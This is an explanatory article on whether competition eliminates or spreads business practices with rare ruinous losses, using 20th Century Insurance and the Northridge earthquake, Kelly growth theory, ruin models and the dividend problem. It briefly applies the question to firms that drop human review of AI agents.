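# Long-run survival versus short-run profit when business practices carry rare catastrophic losses

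## What is the conflict between profit now and survival later?

Some ways of running a business raise profit in almost every year but, very rarely, cause a loss large enough to destroy the firm. An insurer can sell earthquake cover without holding enough money to pay the claims after an earthquake. A fund manager can earn fees by guaranteeing other people's debts. Firms that avoid such practices, or pay for protection against them, earn less for as long as nothing goes wrong. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have argued about whether competition eliminates these practices in the long run, because the firms that use them eventually fail, or spreads them, because those firms grow faster in the meantime and their rivals copy them. The same question now arises for companies that let artificial intelligence act without a person checking what it does.

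### An insurer and an earthquake

20th Century Insurance was a profitable car insurer in Los Angeles's San Fernando Valley. In 1982 it also began selling homeowners' and earthquake policies, and it did not raise its rates for twelve years. By early 1994 it was collecting about $22 million a year in earthquake premiums, charging roughly $300 for $150,000 of cover on a wood-frame house. On 17 January 1994 the Northridge earthquake hit the Valley, where most of its insured homes stood. In some postal districts 90% of its customers filed claims. *20th Century Seeks OK to Triple Quake Rates* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that by May the company expected to pay $600 million and had lost nearly two-thirds of its surplus, the capital an insurer holds against losses.

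The bill grew from $815 million in September to a final figure of $990 million in the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Alleges 20th Century Could Have Avoided Losses* (1996). That equaled 45 years of earthquake premiums at the 1994 rate. If the company had saved every dollar of premium since 1982, it would have had at most about $264 million to meet those claims.

Until that January, the earthquake business brought in money and did the company no visible harm. A financial analyst told the state's regulators that 20th Century's low prices kept other insurers' rates down, so a more cautious insurer could not simply raise its prices to cover the cost of protection. After the earthquake, the company arranged to buy $500 million of reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for about $65 million a year, nearly three times its earthquake premiums. Reinsurers probably charged more after Northridge, but even at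 half that price, the reinsurance would have cost more than the company collected in earthquake premiums.

20th Century survived because American International Group, a much larger insurer, invested in it. AIG put in $216 million in exchange for a stake of up to 43%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$216-Million Rescue Deal Would Revive 20th Century* (1994). Shareholders later sued, alleging that 20th Century should have held more reinsurance; the company answered that it had acted appropriately. California law limited the company's options, because from 1985 it required every seller of homeowners' insurance to offer earthquake cover too. 20th Century could stop offering earthquake cover only if it also stopped selling homeowners' insurance.

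Other insurers also misjudged the danger. Roth (1998), in *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*, put the industry's insured losses from Northridge at $12.5 billion, more than all the earthquake premiums insurers had collected that century. Roth warns against making much of that comparison, since few buildings were covered in the earlier decades. But even after the earthquake, the industry was slow to work out the size of the loss. The first estimate, in February 1994, was $2.5 billion, and it took another seventeen months to reach the full amount. Earlier earthquakes were little guide, with insured losses of about $46 million for San Fernando in 1971 and more than $1 billion for Loma Prieta in 1989, according to the California Department of Insurance. Actuaries call one part of the problem timing risk, which is the risk that losses come before the insurer has collected enough premium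 to pay for them, according to a Casualty Actuarial Society presentation on earthquake cover.

### The terms

A *practice* here means a repeatable way of running part of a business, which a firm can keep, drop or copy. Examples include selling earthquake insurance with small reserves and having a second engineer read every change to a company's software.

*Tail risk* is a small chance of a very large loss, often invisible in a short record of results. The name refers to the far end, or tail, of a probability distribution, where rare and extreme outcomes lie. In *The Greenspan Era*, a speech to central bankers, Rajan (2005) described tail risks as ones that do severe damage with small probability and "offer generous compensation the rest of the time". Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, gave the example of a manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's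 default. The fees arrive on schedule, the results show no extra volatility, and the manager seems to outperform until the borrower defaults. In a later article, *Bankers’ pay is deeply flawed*, Rajan (2008) observed that nobody can measure the skill of a person who writes earthquake insurance without a period long enough to include earthquakes.

The *average return* of a practice is the probability-weighted mean of its possible returns in one period. Suppose a practice earns 10% in 99 years out of 100 and loses everything in the remaining one. Its average return is still high, at 9.9% minus 1%, or 8.9% a year. The average gives the bad year a weight of only one in a hundred, but a firm that has the bad year early never reaches the good years after it. A loss like this, which leaves the firm without the capital to continue, is called *ruin*.

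*Market selection* is the process by which business practices become more or less common as the firms that use them grow, shrink or fail. The idea attracted economists because this can happen without any manager understanding why one practice does better than another.

### Alchian's argument and Friedman's

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began from a flaw in the textbook account of firms as profit maximisers. When the future is uncertain, each action open to a manager has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. His example is close to the insurer's choice. One action has a higher mean and a wider spread, so it might bring larger profits or larger losses, and the other has a lower mean and a narrower spread. Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which action maximises profit, because only one outcome will follow from either action and nobody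 can know in advance which. A manager can prefer one range to the other, but the goal of maximising profit does not determine which to prefer.

Alchian therefore judged firms by their results rather than their motives: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." Firms that make such profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. After some hours, the only travellers still moving will be on that road, and an onlooker may well credit them with foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, different travellers get through, though none of them has changed course. A run of years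 without an earthquake similarly keeps an insurer with thin reserves in business.

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, that under a wide range of circumstances "individual firms behave as if they were seeking rationally ..." (quoted in Dutta and Radner, 1999, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*). He argued that the market selects for such firms. A business that happens to behave this way prospers and can expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and lasts only as long as somebody supplies more from outside, as American International Group did for 20th Century. On this argument, economists could assume that the firms they observe maximise returns, even if no manager ever made the calculation.

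*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two ways competition could select for profitable firms. If firms pay for growth out of past profits, the more profitable ones expand faster and the loss-makers run out of money. If firms raise money from investors, the investors can refuse to fund the bad ones. The paper also describes Stephen Enke's 1951 proposal for reconciling the two positions. In Alchian's account, the survivors are the most profitable of the firms that happen to be competing. Enke thought that in an industry with active competition, the survivors would, in the long run, have to be close to the most profitable possible.

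Later writers tend to overlook the difference between Alchian and Friedman. *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)*, a paper on labour markets and AI governance, credits Alchian with the view that "firms that fail to maximize profit risk elimination". Alchian wrote nearly the opposite, that positive profit is a weaker requirement than maximum profit and that people had confused the two.

### What yearly profits leave out

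Neither argument specifies the period over which to count profits. Firms report results every year, and investors and lenders respond to them, but a large earthquake under a particular valley may come only once in several decades. 20th Century had made money throughout its 36-year history when an earthquake struck, so by the test of realised profit it was a survivor, the kind of firm that selection should favour. The earthquake caused losses that led to its needing a rescue. "Those who suffer losses disappear" is true of such a firm, but the loss can arrive after the firm has spent a decade taking customers from more careful rivals.

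Friedman's version also raises the question of what "expected returns" means. Dutta and Radner note that Friedman thought the mathematical average of money receipts was perhaps the most suitable measure for firms. But a practice with tail risk can have a higher average than the alternatives and still end in ruin, so the firms that maximise the average may not be the ones that survive. Participants in the early debate had little to offer on this point because, as Dutta and Radner also observe, they mostly assumed a world without chance.

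Alchian recognized that firms can last a long time by chance, so a long record does not prove that a practice is sound. He drew on an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, who imagined two million Parisians tossing coins in pairs, with each pair playing until the two players were level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian argued that we cannot infer a firm's quality from its age unless we know how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were.

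Other firms will copy the long-lived one anyway. When managers cannot tell which action is best, they imitate what visibly successful firms have in common, and Alchian thought this explained much of orthodox business practice. Trial and error does not solve this problem, because it works only if people can tell whether a trial succeeded. Ten years of collecting earthquake premiums without an earthquake look like a success even if the policies were underpriced.

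### A careful firm and a risky firm

Two hypothetical firms each start with $100 million in capital and reinvest all their profits. The *careful firm* pays for safeguards and grows 5% every year. The *risky firm* saves that money and grows 12% in ordinary years, but each year it has a 2% chance, its *catastrophe rate*, of a catastrophe that leaves it with only a fraction of its capital. The difference between the two firms' growth rates in ordinary years, seven percentage points, is the *growth gap*.

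| Years elapsed | Careful firm ($m) | Risky firm if no catastrophe yet ($m) | Chance of no catastrophe yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 176 | 90% |
| 10 | 163 | 311 | 82% |
| 20 | 265 | 965 | 67% |
| 35 | 552 | 5,280 | 49% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 28,900 | 36% |

After ten years, the risky firm has most likely had no catastrophe and grown to nearly twice the size of its rival. A catastrophe becomes more likely than not only after about 35 years, which is most of a manager's working life. If a hundred such firms faced independent risks of catastrophe, about 67 would still have had none after two decades. Each of those 67 would be 3.6 times as large as a careful firm of the same age, and they are the firms an imitator would study.

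The risky firm has the higher average return however bad the catastrophe is. Even if the catastrophe destroys all the capital, the average is 11.76% minus 2%, or about 9.8% a year, against 5% for the careful firm. But what the risky firm has left depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a catastrophe in year 21 leaves half the capital, the risky firm drops from $965 million to about $482 million, still well ahead of the careful firm's $279 million. If it leaves a tenth, the risky firm has $96 million, a little less than it started with. Over long periods, compounding depends on the *growth rate*, which is the expected logarithm of the factor by which capital is multiplied each period. If the catastrophe is large enough, the careful firm has the higher growth rate.

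### Why people now ask this about AI

Human review of an AI system's work is one of the steady costs the careful firm pays. Someone has to read each proposed payment or software change before it takes effect, which delays the work. The market selection argument appears in management advice about this kind of review. According to MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Paul Cheek argues in a new book that companies become less competitive when they keep people in the loop on decisions that AI can make more efficiently.

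*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* concludes that people have to supervise AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions themselves) while they run, which is when supervision slows the work most. Agents can take wrong actions that are costly or impossible to reverse. Checking finished output misses some of these errors, and thorough testing beforehand costs more than most firms that use agents can afford.

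Many companies have already moved towards *AI without human checks*, meaning AI systems that act on a firm's behalf with no person reviewing each consequential action. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reported a survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said that they already let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may reflect a different mix of respondents as much as any change of mind, but in both months more than half were willing to skip human review for some changes.

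The comparison with earthquake insurance holds only if the failures that reviewers prevent are rare and large relative to the firm. Frequent small failures would show up in the yearly accounts, and ordinary competition would favor firms that prevent them.

### What the answer depends on

The first factor is the size of the loss. As the year-21 catastrophe shows, a firm that keeps half its capital can survive risks that would ruin a firm left with a tenth. A closely related factor is who bears the loss. 20th Century's shareholders saw the share price fall by almost half in four months, and an outside investor supplied the new capital. If customers or the public bear the loss instead, the firm that took the risk may keep most of its capital, and selection then has little effect.

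The speed at which careless firms gain customers matters because careful firms must still be in business when the catastrophe arrives. 20th Century's prices held down its rivals' rates for years. If careless firms grow much faster and customers switch easily, careful firms may close or give up their safeguards long before the first disaster shows that their caution was justified.

It also matters whether failures are *independent*, hitting firms separately, or *common*, hitting all users of a practice together. Car accidents reach an insurer a few at a time, but the Northridge earthquake hit every insurer in the area on the same morning. The state later surveyed the industry and found that up to 90% of insurers had stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners' policies. Companies that run the same AI model might also fail together.

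Finally, the firm that replaces a failed one may not be careful either. Newcomers can copy the risky practice during the next quiet stretch, and losing business can strongly tempt even firms that remember the disaster to return to it. After regulators let 20th Century leave homeowners' insurance, the company lost more than 120,000 car policies because many customers wanted one insurer for both house and car. The Los Angeles Times' *20th Century Will Resume Quake Coverage* says the company went back to selling earthquake cover because of that loss.

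## How can a practice with a higher average return grow more slowly?

When a firm reinvests its profits, each year's return multiplies its capital, by 1.12 in a year of 12% growth and by 0.1 in a year when a catastrophe takes 90% of it. Capital after many years is the starting capital times all of these multipliers, so one very small multiplier shrinks the result of all the other years, even though that year has very little weight in the average return.

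A firm growing at 12% a year needs about 20 years to recover from a 90% loss. After a 99% loss it needs about 41 years, because it has to grow tenfold twice. Yet if the catastrophe comes once in fifty years on average, raising the loss from 90% to 99% lowers the average annual return by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### From yearly multipliers to a growth rate

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the firm's capital after T years is the logarithm of its starting capital plus the sum of the logarithms of the T yearly multipliers. If the years are independent and the odds stay the same, then by the law of large numbers that sum divided by T approaches the expected logarithm of one year's multiplier, which is the growth rate g. Over a long period, capital therefore grows roughly in proportion to e^(gT), as if it had risen by the same percentage, e^g − 1, every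 year.

For the risky firm, with its 2% catastrophe rate and a loss of 90%, the sum is

g = 0.98 × ln(1.12) + 0.02 × ln(0.1) = 0.111 − 0.046 = 0.065,

or about 6.7% a year. Its average return is 10.0%. So the rare catastrophe costs it over three percentage points of compound growth, but it still beats the careful firm's 5%. If the catastrophe takes 99% instead, the average return slips only to 9.8%, while the second term doubles to 0.092 and compound growth falls to 1.9%. The two firms grow equally fast when the loss is about 95.6%.

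A typical century contains 98 ordinary years and two catastrophes, in any order. Over that century, the careful firm turns $100 million into $13 billion. The risky firm turns the same amount into about $67 billion if each catastrophe takes 90% of what it has, and into about $670 million if each takes 99%.

The *expected* capital of the firm that loses 99% is far higher, at $1.1 trillion. About 98% of that comes from the lucky 13% of possible centuries in which no catastrophe happens and the firm ends with more than $8 trillion.

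Luck of this kind can last a long time. Even with losses of 99%, the risky firm has about a 40% chance of being ahead of the careful one after a hundred years, because it can have one catastrophe and still be ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly concluded that investors who maximise growth can take a very long time to pull ahead when risks are high, as they are in many business ventures.

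### How often can a firm afford a catastrophe?

The same equation gives the catastrophe rate at which the two firms grow equally fast. Below that rate, the risky firm grows faster. The table compares this equal-growth rate with the catastrophe rate at which the firms' average returns are equal.

| Capital lost in a catastrophe | Break-even rate by average return | Break-even rate by growth rate |
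|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.8% a year | 29.5% a year |
| 50% | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 6.3% | 0 |

Average return and long-run growth rate give nearly the same result when losses are small. They diverge as the loss nears the whole of the firm's capital, because a total loss lowers the average return only slightly more than a 90% loss does, but lowers the growth rate far more. Selection by growth therefore works strongly against practices that risk near-total losses and only weakly against those that cause moderate ones. A firm that loses half its capital every fifteen years still outgrows the careful firm, despite its repeated, visible and expensive accidents.

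The outcome also depends heavily on the catastrophe rate. With losses of 99%, compound growth is 6.8% at a catastrophe rate of 1%, well above the careful firm's growth, but 1.9% at a rate of 2%. It would be hard to distinguish the two rates from thirty years of results, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long is 74% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one.

### Certain ruin and rising expected capital

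If the catastrophe takes everything, the logarithm of the multiplier is minus infinity, and no amount of growth in ordinary years can offset it. The firm survives T years with probability 0.98^T, which falls towards zero as T grows, so eventual ruin is certain.

Expected capital nevertheless rises by 9.76% a year, because each year the probability of survival is multiplied by 0.98 and a surviving firm's capital by 1.12, and 0.98 × 1.12 = 1.0976. After a century, expected capital is $1.1 trillion, but there is an 87% chance that the firm no longer exists. After two centuries, expected capital is even larger and the chance of ruin is 98%. The growth in expected capital comes from a shrinking fraction of possible histories in which the firm survives and becomes very large, but a single firm has only one history and will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

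### Kelly's gambler and Breiman's theorems

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) starts with the case of total loss. He imagines a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire in time to bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and bets pay even money, but the wire is noisy. Suppose its tips are right 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything on each game multiplies expected capital by 1.2 every time, but is broke after the first wrong tip.

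Kelly asked instead which fixed fraction to bet to make capital grow fastest. That fraction is the chance of a right tip minus the chance of a wrong one, here 20%, and betting it makes capital grow by about 2% a game. Someone who bets this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction. Kelly worked on communication, and he was interested in the fact that the maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined that rate.

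He stated that the logarithm appears because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", not because of how much the gambler values money. He also described a case where it doesn't apply, in which the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and he may not reinvest his winnings. He should then maximise his average winnings by putting the whole dollar on the best bet. A company that puts the same fixed sum into a separate venture every year, and pays out whatever the ventures earn, is in much the same position. The growth rate is the right measure for a firm whose capital each year depends on what it had left from the year before.

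Kelly had compared only gamblers who bet in fixed proportions. Five years later, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman allowed rival strategies to change with the gambler's past results and proved two things about the strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. First, as the target fortune becomes larger, no other strategy reaches it in a shorter expected time. Second, no other strategy outgrows it, because the ratio of a rival's fortune to the log-maximiser's settles at a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. If the rival's bets never come close to the log-maximiser's, the ratio goes to zero.

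Breiman's proofs assume independent plays, known and unchanging odds, a finite number of possible outcomes, and infinitely divisible money. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later removed the finite-outcome restriction. The theorems also concern the long run, and Breiman showed that someone who needs a particular sum after a fixed number of plays can do better with a different strategy.

Firms meet these conditions only roughly. They don't know the exact odds of an earthquake or of a bad decision by an unsupervised machine, and those odds change. Kelly thought his theory might extend to other economic situations if people could reinvest their profits and vary how much they put into each activity. Being able to vary that amount matters a great deal for the risky firm.

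### Exposing part of the business

So far the risky firm has put its whole business at stake. Suppose it uses the risky practice in only a share f of the business and pays for safeguards in the rest. The exposed part grows 12% in ordinary years and is wiped out in a catastrophe, while the protected part grows 5% whatever happens. The growth rate is then

g(f) = 0.98 × ln(1.05 + 0.07f) + 0.02 × ln(1.05 × (1 − f)),

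which is highest at f = 0.68. With this *Kelly share* exposed, the firm grows 9.8% in ordinary years, keeps about a third of its capital in a catastrophe and compounds at 7.2% over the long run. It outgrows the careful firm, even though the practice itself is now lethal to everything it touches.

*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the best exposure as (pb − (1 − p)a)/(ab) for a gamble that gains a fraction b with probability p and otherwise loses a fraction a. Relative to the protected business, the exposed part gains one-fifteenth in an ordinary year and loses everything in a catastrophe, which again gives 68%. The best exposure is positive whenever the gamble is favourable on average, which here means whenever the catastrophe rate is below 6.25%, the break-even rate by average return for a total loss. The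 average return therefore determines whether to use the practice at all, and the growth rate determines how much to use it.

Moderate errors in estimating the catastrophe rate slow growth only slightly. A firm that believed the rate was 1% would expose 84% of its business, and if the true rate were 2% it would still compound at 6.8%. But past about 95% exposure it falls behind the careful firm, and at 100% ruin is certain. Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing this sort of threshold in gambling. If a gambler repeatedly bets more than a critical fraction of their fortune, it shrinks to nothing, even when the coin is biased in their favour.

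All of this requires the two parts of the firm to be financially separate. 20th Century's earthquake claims drew on the same capital that backed its car policies. A company is fully exposed to a department's risk if that department can bankrupt it, however small the department is.

Firms also tend to close before their capital reaches zero, because lenders or regulators step in. Zhang and colleagues modeled this with a threshold below which the firm stops and its owner receives a fixed remainder. They proved that when capital moves smoothly and the firm could reach the threshold within its planning period, the best exposure is always lower than the Kelly share. The reduction is largest for firms already close to the threshold.

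Catastrophes allow an exception, though, because they make wealth jump. In one of their examples, the owner is closed down if wealth falls below a threshold of 100, and keeps a remainder of 90. A single loss takes wealth from 105 to 81.9, so the owner does better by being closed down than by bearing the loss, because somebody else absorbs the difference. The best exposure can then exceed the Kelly share. *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a related result for an investor choosing between a safe and a risky asset. If the investor can see the return and then take an independent outside option instead, having that option never lowers the growth-maximising share in the risky asset and may raise it.

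### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing that people should not adopt Kelly's rule merely because they have a long time to invest. In standard economic theory, a person assigns a *utility*, or value, to each level of wealth and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Only someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will maximise growth by choosing this way. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarises the objection as being that no single strategy can maximise every utility function.

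Samuelson accepted Breiman's mathematics but did not want to invest for the fastest growth. He opens a 1979 article, reprinted as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), by conceding that the growth-maximiser will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

Kelly betting, which maximises long-run growth, can also go badly for a very long time. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 did not finish ahead, and the worst result was $18. Gamblers who staked half as much had a median of about $8,000, and only 46 of them did not finish ahead.

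Ziemba, who has advised investors on Kelly's method, accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory and recommends smaller bets to people who want more security. He also cites Harry Markowitz's defence of the phrase "in the long run". Markowitz thought it was fine to say that one portfolio does better than another in the long run if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, though it doesn't follow that anyone with a finite life should buy the first one.

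Samuelson's objection seems right as advice to an investor, but it has much less force against a claim about market selection. How large a firm becomes depends on how its capital compounds, and its manager's tastes matter only through the choices they lead to. A manager may prefer a small chance of an immense fortune to steady growth, but the firm will still almost certainly end up smaller than its rivals.

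The growth rate describes the typical history of one firm. The combined capital of a very large number of firms with independent luck can instead follow the average return for a long time, because a few lucky firms grow large enough to make up for the many that fail. Investors who trade with one another also change the prices that determine each other's returns.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters drew a more radical conclusion from the same mathematics. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argued that economists wrongly take expected values as a guide to what happens to one person over time, and that correcting this would resolve many puzzles in their field. In physics, a quantity is *ergodic* if its average across many parallel copies of a system equals its average over time in one copy.

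Peters's best-known example is a coin toss that raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The Santa Fe Institute uses it to introduce his 2025 textbook with Alexander Adamou. On average, wealth rises 5% a toss. But one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over time a player loses about 5% a toss. After two tosses, only one player in four is ahead. A player who bets only the Kelly share, a quarter of their wealth, on each toss gains about 0.6% a toss over time.

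*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a standard machine-learning algorithm on a version of this gamble, letting it learn by trial and error how much to stake. The algorithm's stakes were less destructive than betting everything, but it still ended with less than it started with.

The economists Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, which appeared in the journal that had published him. A summary from the Tinbergen Institute describes his work as resting entirely on elementary errors. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer pointed out that economists do not assume that people maximise expected money, and that a person with logarithmic utility, the most common textbook case, would turn the coin toss down.

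Farmer is right about the coin. Peters justifies the logarithm by how wealth compounds rather than by anyone's psychology, though Kelly had given much the same reason in 1956. Peters's more distinctive claim is that people's attitude to risk should change when gains and losses add instead of multiplying. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested this by having the same people gamble under both conditions. Their choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when wealth multiplied and roughly linear utility when it added, as the theory predicts. This is evidence about how people behave, but it doesn't settle how they should.

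Matthew Ford and John Kay also criticized the theory, arguing that it avoids the real problem of choosing under uncertainty because it applies only where no meaningful uncertainty remains. Peters and his colleagues answered, in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, that the criticism would be justified if the theory did this, but that Ford and Kay had misread it. Other researchers have extended the approach. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) applies it to games, where each player's gamble depends on what the others do.

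The dispute has since returned to expected utility, on which Samuelson based his case. In *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, Peters and Hulme consider an investor who can borrow to buy a risky asset with an expected return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Wealth grows fastest if the investor holds 1.25 times their wealth in the asset, and it shrinks in the long run if they hold more than 2.5 times. An investor who maximises expected utility will exceed 2.5 times if they have less than half the risk aversion of logarithmic utility. Peters and Hulme reason that because more wealth always means more utility, this investor's utility falls in the long run, even though the strategy was meant to maximise it.

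That is true in almost every possible future. But expected utility also counts the few futures in which the huge bet pays off, and for this investor they outweigh all the rest. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026; this is Larry Samuelson of Yale, not Paul) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that, over long horizons, the choices of an expected-utility maximiser generally depend on mixtures of good and bad years that will almost surely never occur. In the standard family of utility functions they study, people with moderate risk aversion choose as if good years were more common than they are, and people with high risk aversion choose as if bad years were more common.

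Suppose the owner of the risky firm that loses 99% in a catastrophe cares only about expected capital. Each kind of year then counts in proportion to its probability times the capital it leaves, which is 0.02 × 0.01 for a catastrophe and 0.98 × 1.12 for an ordinary year. The owner in effect plans as if a catastrophe happened once in about 5,500 years instead of once in fifty. The owner's arithmetic is correct, but over a long enough period the firm will almost certainly end up far smaller than the careful one.

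## Does maximising profit make a firm's ruin certain?

So far both firms have reinvested everything they earned, and only a catastrophe could ruin the risky one. But most owners want to take money out. Once they do, an ordinary run of bad years can also ruin a firm, because money paid to the owners can't absorb losses. Dutta and Radner proved that, under certain conditions, owners who take money out in the most profitable way will eventually bankrupt their firm. Since the start of the twentieth century, actuaries had studied the underlying problem of how much capital a firm needs to survive bad luck.

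### An insurer's reserves

The standard model of ruin comes from the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg, who introduced it in 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér. An insurer starts with reserves u and collects premiums at a steady rate. Claims arrive at random times and have random sizes, all independent of one another. The insurer is ruined if its reserves fall below zero.

Suppose premiums exceed average claims by a safety margin h. If h is zero or negative, ruin is certain, however large the reserves. If h is positive, the insurer has some chance of lasting for ever. When claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that very large claims are extremely rare, the chance of eventual ruin is

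ψ(u) = 1/(1 + h) × e^(−hu/((1 + h)μ)).

An insurer with a 20% margin, a mean claim of 1 and no reserves has an 83% chance of eventual ruin. Reserves of 10 cut this to 16%, and reserves of 20 cut it to 3%. With reserves of 10, halving the margin to 10% raises the chance of ruin from 16% to 37%.

The insurer can survive forever only because its reserves tend to grow. Most of the risk of ruin comes early, before the margin has built up large reserves.

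An insurer needs much larger reserves if enormous claims are more likely than under an exponential distribution. Suppose the chance that a claim exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)². The mean claim is still 1, but the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a claim larger than x falls slowly as x grows. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) sets out the classical results for both cases. With heavy tails and large reserves u, the chance of ruin is roughly the expected amount by which one claim exceeds the reserves, divided by hμ. Here that is 5/(1 + u), so doubling large reserves only roughly halves the chance of ruin. To reduce that chance to 0.5%, the insurer needs reserves of about 1,000, compared with about 31 for exponential claims.

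With exponential claims, ruin usually follows a run of bad luck, during which managers can see the reserves shrinking. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) explains that heavy-tailed claims follow the "principle of a single big jump", in which one very large claim causes nearly all the damage. An insurer facing such claims may therefore look well capitalised the day before it is ruined.

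Many small claims can have the same effect if they arrive together. Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, represent a natural disaster as a jump in the insurer's clock, so that months of claims arrive at once. The expected total of claims stays the same, but the chance of ruin rises and, depending on how the clock jumps, can fall arbitrarily slowly as reserves grow. In a simpler calculation, if the insurer with reserves of 10 faces claims one-tenth as often but ten times as large, its chance of ruin rises from 16% to 71%, even though premiums and expected total claims are unchanged.

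### Paying out the profits

Lundberg's insurer never pays its owners anything. In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that a company should instead pay dividends so as to maximise their expected discounted total up to ruin, as *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) recounts. In many versions of the problem the best policy is a *barrier* strategy, in which the company pays nothing while its capital is below a certain level and pays out any capital above that level.

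This policy makes ruin certain. In *Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem*, Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues (2018) call that "rather an undesirable conclusion" and add a limit on how soon ruin may come. Dutta and Radner accepted the conclusion and asked what it implied for Friedman's claim that markets select profit maximisers.

In the simplest version of Dutta and Radner's model, a firm's earnings over any period follow a normal distribution, with mean m and variance s per year. Earnings add to capital, payouts reduce it, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. The owner chooses when and how much to pay out. Profit means the expected value of all payouts, discounted at an interest rate r. Dutta and Radner considered defining profit as discounted earnings instead, but an owner who maximised those would never pay investors anything.

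Consider what the owner should do with one more dollar. Paid out, it is worth exactly a dollar. Kept in the firm, it lowers the risk of failure and so protects all future payouts. That protection is worth a great deal when capital is low and less and less as capital grows. At some level, b*, a dollar kept is worth only a dollar, and beyond that the owner does better to take the money. If p and −q are the positive and negative solutions of (s/2)z² + mz − r = 0, the level is

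b* = 2 ln(q/p)/(p + q).

Capital therefore never stays above b*. Each time it is at that level, there is some chance that a losing streak will take it to zero before it recovers. That chance may be small, but it doesn't shrink with time, because the firm never keeps a larger reserve. If the firm continues this way indefinitely, it is certain to be ruined eventually.

For a firm that earns $10 million a year on average, the formulas give these results:

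| Standard deviation of yearly earnings | Interest rate | Payout level b* | Average time to failure from b* | Value of one more dollar when capital is almost gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | 5% | $84m | 121 years | $8.10 |
| $40m | 5% | $144m | 26 years | $2.50 |
| $20m | 10% | $57m | 28 years | $4.20 |

An impatient owner keeps a thinner cushion, and doubling the interest rate cuts the firm's expected life by more than three-quarters.

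The owner may also be able to choose between practices whose returns differ in mean and variance. Dutta and Radner found that a profit maximiser whose capital is nearly gone picks the practice with the best chance of survival. As capital grows, the owner accepts more risk, and at b* picks the practice with the highest mean return, however variable it is, just as if bankruptcy were impossible.

### How much the certainty of ruin matters

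Any fixed ceiling on capital, however high, makes ruin certain, but a high enough ceiling can delay it so long that the firm is, for practical purposes, permanent. If the first firm in the table starts with $84 million and lets its capital build up to twice b*, about $168 million, before paying anything out, its expected life rises from 121 years to more than 8,500. The payouts are then worth about $148 million instead of $200 million, so the owner gives up about a quarter of the firm's value.

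A larger buffer helps this much only because the model has no catastrophes. Capital changes continuously, so it can reach zero only by passing through every level in between. If the firm also faces a 2% chance each year of losing $200 million at once, it lasts less than 50 years on average with either buffer. To survive such a loss without new money, it must have let its capital grow past $200 million beforehand.

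A firm can do that if it pays out less than it earns. Dutta and Radner give the example of a firm without catastrophes that pays a fixed amount w each year, like the interest on a perpetual bond. Starting with capital y, it survives for ever with probability

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

if w is below m, and with probability zero otherwise. If the first firm in the table starts with $84 million and pays out $5 million a year, half its average earnings, it has an 88% chance of never failing. At $9 million a year the chance is 34%, and at $10 million it is zero.

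### Why investors fund firms that hold money back

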